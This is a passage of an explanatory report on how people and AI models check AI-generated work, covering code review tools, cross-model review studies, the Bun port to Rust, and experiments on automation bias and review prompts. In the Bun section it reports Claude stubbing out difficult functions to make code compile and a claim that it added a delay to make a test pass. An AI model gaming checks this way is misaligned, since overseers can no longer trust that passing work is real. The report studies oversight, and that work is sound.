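A third kind of evidence comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a Google research programme that surveys software professionals. Its latest annual survey, *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development*, ran from 13 June to 21 July 2025. More than 80 per cent of respondents believed AI had made them more productive, and 30 per cent had little or no trust in the code it wrote. DORA measures instability by how often releases cause failures and how much unplanned repair work follows, which is closer to measuring escaped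 errors than counting reverts is.

The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) notes that greater use of AI was linked to lower delivery throughput in DORA's 2024 survey but to higher throughput in 2025. It was linked to instability in both years. The change in throughput could reflect better tools or more practice in using them, but DORA also measured the outcomes differently in 2025. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the improvement was definite but not huge.

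The DORA survey and the data from He's company differ in what they measure and the period they cover. DORA compared people who use AI more with people who use it less and asked them about failures, so AI use and failures could be linked because teams with unstable software turn to AI for help. Respondents may also remember the number of failures better than the rate, and teams that release twice as often have more failures to remember at the same failure rate. The survey ended before the models of late 2025 arrived, whereas He's data run to April 2026. Newer models may have made releases more stable, but a fair test would need the same measure of failure before and after they arrived.

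DORA's researchers think the early difficulties may pass. @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026) summarises their June 2026 report on the returns from AI, which describes an initial dip in productivity as normal. The causes include the extra time developers need to verify AI's code and bottlenecks in testing and approval. On this view, a company should budget for the dip and expand testing and approval before the code arrives. The company in He's study expanded human review much less than its output grew, so it is a poor test of that advice.

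### Did AI reduce the developers' work?

For *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, a February 2026 *Harvard Business Review* article, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye spent eight months observing staff at an American technology company with about 200 employees and interviewed more than 40 people. The company offered AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them. Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into more of the day, often without being asked.

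The law of stretched systems predicts more work, and employees took it on without managers having to impose it. AI made starting a task so easy that they did things they would previously have left to someone else or not attempted. They also sent prompts during lunch or just before leaving their desks, and kept several AI tasks running at once. Work that feels like a quick experiment is hard for managers to limit, because it doesn't appear in anyone's plan.

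The study describes in detail how this happens, but it covers one company and has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the change AI caused. It also didn't measure whether busier people let more errors through. Records from He and colleagues show a similar but smaller change. Between early 2025 and April 2026, developers' average active days rose from 14.1 to about 15.2 a month, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent. Most of the extra output came from developers doing more on each day they worked, as daily pull requests rose from 1.4 to 2.5.

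Developers' own reports are more favourable. IT Masters Mag's *Atlassian* reports that 80 per cent of the 1,155 developers surveyed by the software company Atlassian in 2026 said AI let them get more done without working longer. But the share who said they saved at least ten hours a week fell from 68 to 26 per cent in a year, and 49 per cent spent four or more hours a week managing AI tools. The survey may differ from the observational study because a developer who sends a prompt over lunch may not count it as working longer, while a researcher watching her would.

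At the company Ranganathan and Ye studied, product managers and designers began writing code with AI, and engineers had to correct it, coach the people who had produced it and finish their half-complete pull requests. Much of this happened in chat messages or quick conversations at someone's desk. Something similar may have happened at the company in He's study, where managers had the largest proportional rise in pull requests after adopting AI, about 86 per cent. GitHub's records include only reviews done on the site, so if engineers there also helped colleagues informally, their reviewing load more than doubled.

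## AI as a reviewer of code

When code arrives faster than people can review it, a company can have software do some of the reviewing. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, Anthropic's announcement of its own product, describes one such tool. When a programmer opens a pull request, several AI agents look for bugs in parallel. The tool tries to verify each suspected bug, discards those that look like false alarms, and ranks the rest by severity. It posts one summary on the pull request, with comments beside particular lines.

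The agents can also read code that the programmer didn't change, which they would need to do to find the invoicing program that still reads pence as pounds. In Anthropic's example, the tool was reviewing a change to TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, when it found an old bug in neighbouring code that silently wiped a store of encryption keys at every synchronisation.

The designers have to decide in advance how strictly to filter the reviewer's findings. A strict filter spares programmers false alarms but discards some real bugs.

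### Adding a check, choosing what people see, or replacing them

A company can add the AI's comments to a pull request that a colleague will still review. It can let the AI choose which changes a colleague reviews, much as a risk score determined which mammograms a second radiologist read. Or it can merge changes that only the AI has reviewed.

Anthropic sells its tool as an added check, and the tool does not approve pull requests. An added check can only reduce escaped errors if the human reviewer reads as carefully as before. If the AI chooses which changes people see, any error in a change it passes will escape unless a test catches it. An AI that replaces the human reviewer also needs the power to stop a change. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that an advisory review can record a rejection while the change goes ahead.

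A company can move from one use to another without deciding to. The figures from He and colleagues imply that by April 2026 at least 16 per cent of pull requests at the company they studied had an automated reviewer and no human one.

### Findings, false alarms and waiting time

Anthropic, which developed the tool, runs it on nearly all its own pull requests and supplied the figures given here. The share of pull requests that receive substantive review comments has risen from 16 per cent before the tool to 54 per cent. The tool flags problems in 84 per cent of changes of more than 1,000 lines (7.5 on average) and in 31 per cent of changes under 50 lines (0.5 on average). Engineers mark fewer than 1 per cent of its findings as incorrect. In one case it flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a service's authentication, and the engineer said afterwards that they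 wouldn't have caught it.

The rise from 16 to 54 per cent doesn't show that people examine more changes. The second figure apparently includes the tool's own comments, so it could have reached 54 per cent even if human reviewers had stopped commenting. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that bots' comments make review look more thorough unless researchers count them separately. The 1 per cent figure probably understates the rate of false alarms, since an engineer who ignores a doubtful finding may not bother to mark it.

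Independent evidence is less favourable. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6 per cent of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5 per cent of those from people. Developers therefore dealt with about six AI suggestions for each one they used, though some of those they rejected may have been correct but not worth the trouble. The AI suggestions they adopted were associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than those from people, and larger, more complex code is harder to review later.

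Effectiveness also varied widely among the 16 AI review tools in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), which examined more than 22,000 comments. Comments were more likely to lead to a change if they were short, included code, or came from a review that somebody had asked for. The last effect may reflect the programmer more than the tool, since someone who asks for a review probably intends to act on it.

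There is little evidence that AI reviewers get changes merged sooner. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies, reporting that AI reviewers can reduce manual effort but may add comments without shortening the review. Anthropic's tool takes about 20 minutes per review on average, which matters little when a pull request waits days for a colleague. It also costs $15 to $25 per review, and InfoQ (2026) reports that some commenters doubted that this was practical for teams with many pull requests. He's company had 44.3 pull requests per developer per month, which would cost nearly $900 per developer each month at $20 per review.

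### Do people comment less once an AI has reviewed?

A company could test whether an AI reviewer changes how much people comment by switching it on for a random half of its pull requests and counting only human comments. The available evidence is much less direct. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked open-source AI research projects from early 2024, when it detected no AI-written pull requests, until it detected AI in 17 per cent of them. Human comments per thousand changed lines fell over that period, even on changes with no sign of AI. The researchers think reviewers may be paying less attention. However, the rate would also fall if changes got longer and each still received the same number of comments.

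At He's company, people commented on a smaller share of pull requests as automated review spread, but their heavier workload could explain the drop even if the AI's comments had no effect.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes Duma's finding that many AI-written pull requests receive no review, and that automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing on the rest. When people take part, they often steer the agent that wrote the code instead of independently reviewing its work. These instructions can look like reviews in the records.

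It might be sensible for people to comment less on bugs and leave them to AI, but this is safe only if the AI finds the bugs that people no longer look for. More than 95 per cent of the AI comments in *Human-AI Synergy* were about defects or improvements to the code, whereas people also asked questions to understand a change, discussed testing and passed on knowledge. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on 24 interviews and a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, reports that AI is shifting reviewers' attention towards design and intent.

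### How much a second check removes

Suppose that a first check misses 20 per cent of errors and so does a second. The share that escapes both is

share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses.

If two checks each miss 20 per cent of defects and are independent, the second misses 20 per cent of whatever the first missed, and 4 per cent of defects escape both (0.2 × 0.2). If the second misses 80 per cent of what the first missed, 16 per cent escape (0.2 × 0.8).

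Measuring the second check on its own won't show how much it overlaps with the first. If the first check catches 800 of 1,000 errors, a second check that overlaps heavily with it might miss 160 of the remaining 200 and 40 of the 800 already caught. Its own miss rate is then also 20 per cent, but only 40 of the 800 errors it finds are new. Adding more such checks reduces the remaining errors slowly. If each misses 80 per cent of the errors that got past the earlier checks, a company needs eight of them after the first to bring the overall miss rate below 4 per cent.

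*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides figures for this formula. The test used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. A fresh session of the same model found 56 of them. A second review by that model raised the total to 64, while a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised it to 85.

| | Errors the first review missed | Also missed by the second | Escaped both |
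|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, then Claude again | 94 | 86 (91%) | 57% |
| Claude, then GPT-5.4 | 94 | 65 (69%) | 43% |

GPT-5.4 missed 57 per cent of all the errors but 69 per cent of those Claude had missed, so the two models tended to miss the same errors. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 96 errors between them.

The gain from changing models may come partly from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as one by each model, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. However, on the ten pieces of code alone, a single Claude review scored slightly higher than a GPT-5.4 review. Song also could not check the Claude records against the model's raw output. A program selected which findings counted by matching line numbers and keywords. It matched only about three findings in ten to a planted error, though some of the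 others may have been real defects.

### Do models overlook their own mistakes?

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, then review their own drafts and each other's. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a complete program, so it could break a working draft as well as fix a faulty one.

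| Writer | Reviewer | Faulty drafts repaired | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Self-review clearly helped GPT-5.5, which repaired nearly two thirds of its own faulty drafts. Having a different model review the drafts helped GPT-5.5's a little more, but made Claude's worse overall. The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more here than whether it was a different model.

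A larger experiment from Amazon gives better evidence of shared blind spots. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had ten models review code that the same ten models had written for real Python projects. Each model contributed 109 faulty solutions, each paired with a correct solution it had produced for the same task on another attempt. The reviewers could write and run tests but weren't told which model had written the code.

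None of the models was a reliable judge. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, yet it accepted 77 per cent of the faulty code and rejected 8 per cent of the correct code. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40 per cent of the faulty code but rejected 58 per cent of the correct code. Suppose a company used the models to choose which changes people see, and 100 out of 1,000 changes were faulty. At these rates, Claude Opus 5.5 would accept 77 faulty changes and reject 72 correct ones, while GPT-6 Astra would accept 40 faulty changes and reject 522 correct ones.

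| AI that chooses | Changes people see | Faulty changes among them | Faulty changes in a random selection of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93 | 23 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 586 | 60 | 59 |

Opus 5.5 would find more than twice as many faulty changes as random selection, but 77 would still go through unseen. Astra would do no better than random selection.

The models also accepted more of their own faulty code than of other models'. Opus 5.5 accepted 91 per cent of its own and 75 per cent of other models', while three GPT models accepted 68 to 82 per cent of their own and 37 to 52 per cent of other models'. But the GPT models also rejected much less of their own correct code, so they were more likely to approve their own code whether or not it was correct. A model may interpret an ambiguous request the same way when it writes code and when it reviews it, which would make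 it more likely to approve its own work.

Agents usually submit their work once their own tests pass, so most of these errors had already survived a first check. The acceptance rates are therefore close to the second factor in the formula. Opus 5.5 did worse than the example's 80 per cent when reviewing its own work and slightly better when reviewing other models' work. But these errors were unusually hard to find, and a reviewer would presumably catch a larger share of ordinary errors. AI also wrote the task descriptions, and no person has reviewed them, so some of the code counted as faulty may follow a reasonable reading of the request.

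Models can recognise some of their own mistakes if told what to look for. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers took 89 pieces of AI-written code that they had proved insecure and asked each model to review its own for security flaws. The models identified 70 as vulnerable. Because every piece had a flaw, the result doesn't show how often the models would wrongly flag safe code.

Information from outside the model can also help. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that "verification failed", the agents repaired 28 to 60 per cent of newly failing tests, compared with 8 to 30 per cent without that message. In a follow-up with two of the models, telling the agents once which tests had failed worked about as well as telling them over three rounds that something was wrong.

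### Porting Bun to Rust in 11 days

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that had made Bun crash. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is his own account of the work. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model.

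The merged change added just over a million lines. Sumner would have had to read about two and a half lines per second to review them all in eleven ten-hour days. He relied instead on existing tests, AI reviewers and close attention to the process that produced the code.

Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against the Rust version. They make more than a million checks of what the program does. Before translating all 1,448 files, Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files. For each piece of work, one Claude session wrote the code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied their corrections. The two reviewers saw the code but not the writer's reasoning. They caught, for example, a bug that would have made the program release the same memory twice.

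Sumner watched the sessions' output and changed their instructions when the same fault kept appearing. When Claude was getting code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. He also checked that the reviewers were catching real differences, and read "a lot of the code" beside the original. He merged the change after confirming that the tests were actually running and that all of them passed on six platforms.

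He reports that the port broke 19 known things that used to work, all since fixed, and that the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one. One of the regressions got past the tests and two AI reviewers. The translated code set a limit using a value of 64, marked as a placeholder in a comment beside it, when the original value was at least 2,048. As a result, Bun could store about 270,000 long filenames instead of 8.4 million, and real projects reached the limit. Because of the comment, a person reading that line would have had a good chance of noticing the problem.

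Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one, the program did necessary work inside a debugging check, which Rust removes from the version users receive. One would expect a writer and reviewers based on the same model to share this kind of error, but a tired person comparing two nearly identical passages could miss it too.

Nineteen problems is a small number for a change of this size, but these are only the ones found by July 2026, when the Rust version was available as a preview and not yet as a numbered release. The preview already had real users. Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had used it since 17 June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own copy.

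Passing tests is weak evidence that code is secure, or that it behaves correctly in cases no test covers. Sumner's team later ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began feeding random input to Bun's parsers around the clock, which led to about 15 further fixes that people reviewed. About 4 per cent of the code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust's compiler can't fully guarantee that memory is used correctly. *slopcoding at 90k github stars*, a critical blog post, quotes a Rust programmer who says he found several memory errors in the code within minutes, and another person who says Claude added a delay to one test to make it pass. These critics' claims are unverified, but Sumner's statement that no tests were skipped or deleted doesn't rule out that a few were altered.

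A port is also an unusually favourable case for this method. The old program defines what the new one should do, and the translating model didn't have to write the tests, which had taken years of work. A team that asks AI for a new feature has no earlier version to compare it with, and if the same model writes both the code and the tests, a misunderstanding of the request may appear in both.

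## Experiments on time pressure and prompts to check

At the software company that doubled its pull requests, the workload and the tools changed at the same time, so its records can't show which change made people check less. Experimenters can change one thing at a time, and they have shortened deadlines, made errors rarer and added prompts meant to make people check more carefully.

### Ten seconds to judge a slide

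Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue, first unaided and then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Doctors need to know the percentage of tumour cells because a genetic test can give a false negative if the sample contains too few. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working model, and about half of its estimates contained substantial errors.

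The researchers counted a judgement as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 per cent as the true figure, since one common form of DNA sequencing needs at least that share. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted judgements, or 7 per cent, someone who had been right alone switched to the wrong side to agree with the AI, and in another 29 someone switched from the wrong side to the right one. People who switched sides to agree with the AI were therefore wrong more often than right, although the AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average.

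| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, unaided | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Correct judgements overturned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Weight given to own earlier estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight given to AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Given these weights, an AI estimate ten points higher would have raised the final estimate by about 4.1 points without the countdown and 4.8 points with it. Pressure made people rely more on the AI, but it didn't make them abandon correct judgements more often. With only 19 cases in each column, though, the experiment could have missed a change of about four percentage points in either direction. The larger errors under pressure could also be due to chance, since the 8.4-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points.

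The 7 per cent figure is hard to interpret for two other reasons. It is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among judgements where the AI was wrong must be higher. Some of the 38 may also be ordinary inconsistency, because people often give different estimates when they see the same slide twice, and no group repeated the task without AI to measure this.

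### Does more time make people less reliant?

Earlier experiments found conflicting effects of deadlines. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes one in which people with more time were more likely to drop their first decision and accept the AI's advice. The order of events may explain the difference, because someone who has already decided needs time to take in the advice, while someone who sees the advice first needs time to doubt it. Rosbach's participants made their second judgement with the AI's estimate in view, just as a doctor works with a drafted reply on the screen.

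Taking longer doesn't always improve the result either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who spent longer on a decision were more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong, but also when it was right. They chose how long to spend, so this may be partly because they spent longer on harder cases. There was also weak evidence that people accepted more wrong advice when the stakes were higher. If the effect is real, it complicates Hollnagel's view that people sacrifice efficiency when the demand for safety is stronger, because a worried person may see following the AI as the safe choice.

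*Offloading Score* (2026) gave 40 people either one hour or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. It took it as given that the shorter deadline would increase reliance on AI, and used this assumption to test a new measure of reliance. That is a reasonable way to test a measure, but it makes the experiment weak evidence about the effect of deadlines.

### When errors are rare

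People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported it in visual searches in 2005 and in newly trained airport security screeners in 2013. *Too Much of the Same* (2026), a paper on systems that pass some of their cases to people, cites both studies.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern among people who label data. In one experiment, they missed more than half the targets when 10 per cent of items were targets, and wrongly flagged more than half the non-targets when 90 per cent were.

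This matters for AI because a better model makes fewer errors, and each one that remains is therefore rarer. Part of the effect is a sensible response to the odds. A reviewer has to decide how suspicious a draft must look before she calls it faulty. If she wants to make as few mistakes as possible in total, she should demand stronger evidence when faults are rare. In the standard model of detection, her threshold should be

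*d′*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d′*,

where *p* is the share of drafts that are faulty and *d′* is the measure of discrimination that Gan and Gan used. The table shows what happens when *d′* is 2, an illustrative value.

| Faulty drafts | Faults missed | Correct drafts flagged | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% | 79 |
| 10% | 54% | 1.8% | 54 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.05% | 9 |

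The reviewer has the same ability in every row. When the AI's error rate falls from 10 per cent to 1, she goes from missing about half the errors to missing nearly all. The number of missed errors still falls, but by a factor of six instead of ten.

If an AI makes half as many errors, more will get past the reviewer only if the reviewer's miss rate more than doubles. That is impossible for anyone who already misses half, as the doctors in Biro's simulation did. The low-prevalence effect is therefore a poor argument against more accurate AI. But it suggests that a human check will become less useful as the AI improves, and that an organisation can't count on the same reviewer to keep catching the same share of errors.

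She could avoid most of the effect by treating a missed error as much worse than a false alarm. If she counts it as ten times worse, she misses only 15 per cent of faults when one draft in ten is faulty. But she also flags 17 per cent of the correct drafts, and somebody has to check those again, which gives a reviewer with a quota a good reason not to work this way.

Adding reviewers may not help if they decide by majority. In the labelling experiments, combining several people's judgements reduced misses in almost every condition, but not where individuals missed more than half the targets. This exception follows from majority voting. If three reviewers each independently miss 54 per cent of faults, their majority vote misses 56 per cent. If one objection is enough to stop a draft, only 16 per cent of faults get past all three, but there are more false alarms.

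All these experiments involved images or labels, and the effect is probably weaker where a check gives a definite answer. A lawyer who looks up an invented case won't find it, no matter how rare such cases are, but she may be less inclined to look if they are rare. Researchers could test this directly by giving reviewers drafts from one AI, with errors planted in 20, 5 or 1 per cent of them.

### Highlighting suspect passages

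Software can counter the low-prevalence effect by showing people where errors are most likely, as PRAIM's safety net did with suspicious mammograms. Researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tried this with generated text. They gave 140 of Accenture's research professionals 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles from ChatGPT's output.

Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* describes an experiment that compared three versions of AI output. The full version highlighted text in purple if it matched the prompt or known sources and in orange if it might be untrue, and used blue for things mentioned in the prompt but missing from the output. The medium version used two kinds of highlighting, and a control group saw plain text.

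Chakraborty (2024), in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*, reports that full highlighting helped people find more errors and omissions but slowed them down. The researchers thought the medium version, which marked only errors and omissions, struck the best balance. Full highlighting also marked text that was probably correct in purple, which probably took up readers' time. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* reports that some friction raised accuracy without adding significantly to the time. Neither Stackpole nor Chakraborty gives the number of errors caught or the minutes spent, so we can't calculate from their accounts how many more errors people caught per added minute. Accenture, where Chakraborty is chief responsible AI officer, also developed the tool.

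Participants in all three groups were equally likely to say they had become more aware of what errors to look for. The researchers took this as a sign of overconfidence. It could also mean that the highlights pointed out particular errors without teaching participants how to find others. In that case, people would depend on the highlighter and might pay less attention than before to errors in unmarked text.

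### Questions people must answer first

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried making people think before they could accept an AI's work. In an online study, they gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-generated plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans had a planted flaw, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

One group had to choose a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether it identified the flaw.

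People who had answered the question about assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and those who had answered the "what if" question accepted it most often. Participants nevertheless found the "what if" question more helpful. The difference between these two groups in accepting flawed work was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. The results therefore show that the choice of question matters, but not that asking one is better than asking none.

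A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, seems to contradict the first. In it, people asked about assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of an accurate answer (odds ratio 0.45). But it also reverses the raw order of all four groups and shows people as more accurate on the flawed tasks, where the raw figures show them as less accurate. This would happen if the analysis had mistakenly modelled the odds of an inaccurate answer. If so, the odds ratio supports asking about assumptions, and more strongly than the raw comparison does. Until somebody confirms how the outcome was coded, the trial can't settle whether the question helps.

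The groups reported similar mental effort, which suggests that the questions were not a heavy burden. But effort ratings can't be converted into errors caught per minute.

### Looking for an agent's mistakes

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of people checking an AI agent that finds information on the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent records its steps with screenshots, so a user can in principle trace every mistake.

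Users often overlooked small mistakes that changed the answer. One task in the first study was to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and guessed it, and only three of those users noticed.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text that linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The third study compared the agent's ordinary display with a new one that combined the checklist, the short text and the full record.

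| Display | Faulty outputs caught | Average time per output |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 6 min 31 s |
| Linked text | 12 of 23 | 6 min 30 s |
| Checklist | 15 of 23 | 8 min 45 s |
| Ordinary display | 13 of 24 | 3 min 53 s |
| Combined display | 13 of 24 | 3 min 41 s |

The checklist caught three more errors than the linked text and took about 79 more minutes over 35 outputs, or 26 minutes for each additional error. Compared with the flowchart, it took about 13 more minutes for each additional error. These figures are rough, because each summary came with different tasks and participants talked through their reasoning as they worked, but they show the scale of the extra time. Spending 26 minutes to catch a wrong answer is worthwhile if the error would waste an hour of somebody's time, but few people would spend that long to correct a restaurant recommendation.

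In the third study, every participant used both displays and the researchers balanced the tasks across the displays, so the comparison is fairer. With the combined display, participants spent about 12 seconds less on each output but caught no more errors. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 73 to 77 per cent, because they rejected two fewer correct outputs. People who missed an error were also more confident with the combined display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. That was higher than the 4.2 average for people who caught the error using the same display.

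The display may have encouraged this by putting a green tick beside each requirement the agent had recorded as met. The researchers added the ticks by hand but relied on the agent's own account, so requirements it wrongly recorded as met were ticked too, and a person who relied on the ticks was not checking independently. In the second study, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out properly, and the flowchart, which emphasised the plan most, had the lowest detection rate.

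### Leaving the confident cases to the AI

These interventions all try to improve how a person checks the AI's work. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) ask which cases a person should check at all. In their online experiment, people judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the probability that the statement was true.

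The method needs only one curve from the data. Let *x* be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and *V*(*x*) the share of statements with that probability that people classify correctly when they see *x*. If the probabilities are well calibrated, an AI deciding alone is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The designer automates a case when this probability exceeds *V*(*x*) and sends it to a person otherwise.

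When the AI was confident, people who saw its estimate were less accurate than the AI alone, mainly because they trusted their own information too much, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also put less effort into these cases, but this did little harm. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones together with the AI's estimate. Leaving out the estimate made almost no difference, because an uncertain estimate adds little information.

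The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose an AI is 95 per cent accurate on 700 statements and 60 per cent accurate on another 300. People who see its estimates get 90 per cent of the first group right and 75 per cent of the second, and spend two minutes on each statement.

| Who decides | Errors | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 155 | 0 min |
| People decide everything | 145 | 2,000 min |
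| People decide the uncertain 300 | 110 | 600 min |

Checking the uncertain statements removes 45 errors, or one every 13 minutes. Checking the other 700 would take another 1,400 minutes and add 35 errors. Selective automation also reduces the low-prevalence problem, because the AI would be wrong on 40 per cent of the statements people see, compared with 15.5 per cent if they saw them all.

The policy depends on the AI's ability to identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. Designers can recalibrate a classifier if they have enough past cases with known answers, but a drafted letter can be wrong in many ways and usually comes without a probability that it is correct. In code review, GPT-6 Astra's verdicts identified faulty changes no better than random selection. In the example, 35 errors would also go out unreviewed. That might be acceptable for trivia, but a hospital would want to know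 which 35 cases were wrong and would have to keep sampling the automated cases to find out.

Some organisations will insist that a person makes every decision. When people made the decisions, they did significantly better with the AI's estimate than without it, and a three-level signal, like a traffic light, worked about as well as the exact probability.

### Would the results hold for people with quotas?

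Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists are usually short of time because they have many cases, not because each case has a countdown. A countdown gives every slide the same ten seconds, but a pathologist with a quota can glance at the easy slides and save her time for the hard ones. She may do better than the experiment suggests if she can tell which are which, and worse if she deals with the backlog by approving some work without reading it.

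Tate and Yang describe the second response in *Like drinking from a firehose*, drawing on an industry panel they organised. Someone with a generative AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, but the expert who has to approve it needs hours, and reviewers sometimes "let it go". If one colleague produces a report every half hour through a 7.5-hour day, a single reviewer has 36 seconds per page to keep up. This is commentary based on a panel discussion, so it can't show how common the problem is.

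A quota also makes it harder to spare the time a prompt takes. The Accenture staff had 70 hours for two summaries and could easily spare extra minutes. If a prompt adds two minutes to each of 30 drafts a day, a reviewer needs another hour. If she doesn't get that hour, she has to take the time from the rest of her checking, and the net gain could be zero even if the prompt works as well as it did in the trial.

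Errors were also much more common in these experiments than in most workplaces. Half the outputs in Grunde-McLaughlin's third study and three fifths of the plans in Ghosh's were wrong. Participants who expect to find errors presumably look harder. Ghosh's participants were also promised a bonus for good feedback, whereas many employees are rewarded for how much they produce. Both differences suggest that people at work miss more errors than these participants did. However, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) points out that its participants may have been less diligent than usual because the images came without any clinical background.

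Researchers could test the effect of quotas by giving one group of reviewers 20 drafts to check in an afternoon and another group 60, with the same proportion of planted errors. Recording the time spent on each draft would show whether the busier group hurried through all its drafts or skipped some.

### Do prompts wear off?

None of the intervention trials lasted long enough to show whether people get used to a prompt. Ghosh's participants saw theirs five times in about an hour, and the Accenture staff wrote two summaries. There are good reasons to expect the effect to fade. A reviewer who keeps finding nothing wrong may decide, like Hollnagel's saw operator, that the precaution is unnecessary, or may learn which answer lets her proceed fastest. Chakraborty recommends that companies keep testing such nudges after they introduce them.

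How quickly a prompt loses its effect probably depends on how often it appears on a faulty draft. If 2 per cent of drafts are faulty and every draft carries the prompt, 49 out of 50 prompts are on drafts with nothing wrong. If software can narrow the prompt to a tenth of drafts and still cover half the faulty ones, reviewers see far fewer prompts and one in ten is on a faulty draft. The other half of the faulty drafts would carry no prompt, so reviewers would still need another reason to read them.

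An employer could measure how much the effect of prompts declines by switching them on for a random half of its drafts and planting a few known errors in both halves. If reviewers catch clearly more of the planted errors in the prompted half in the first week but not in the twelfth, the prompts have lost their effect. Planting errors would also make faults less rare, which might keep reviewers more alert in both halves. Somebody would have to remove every planted error before the work goes out.
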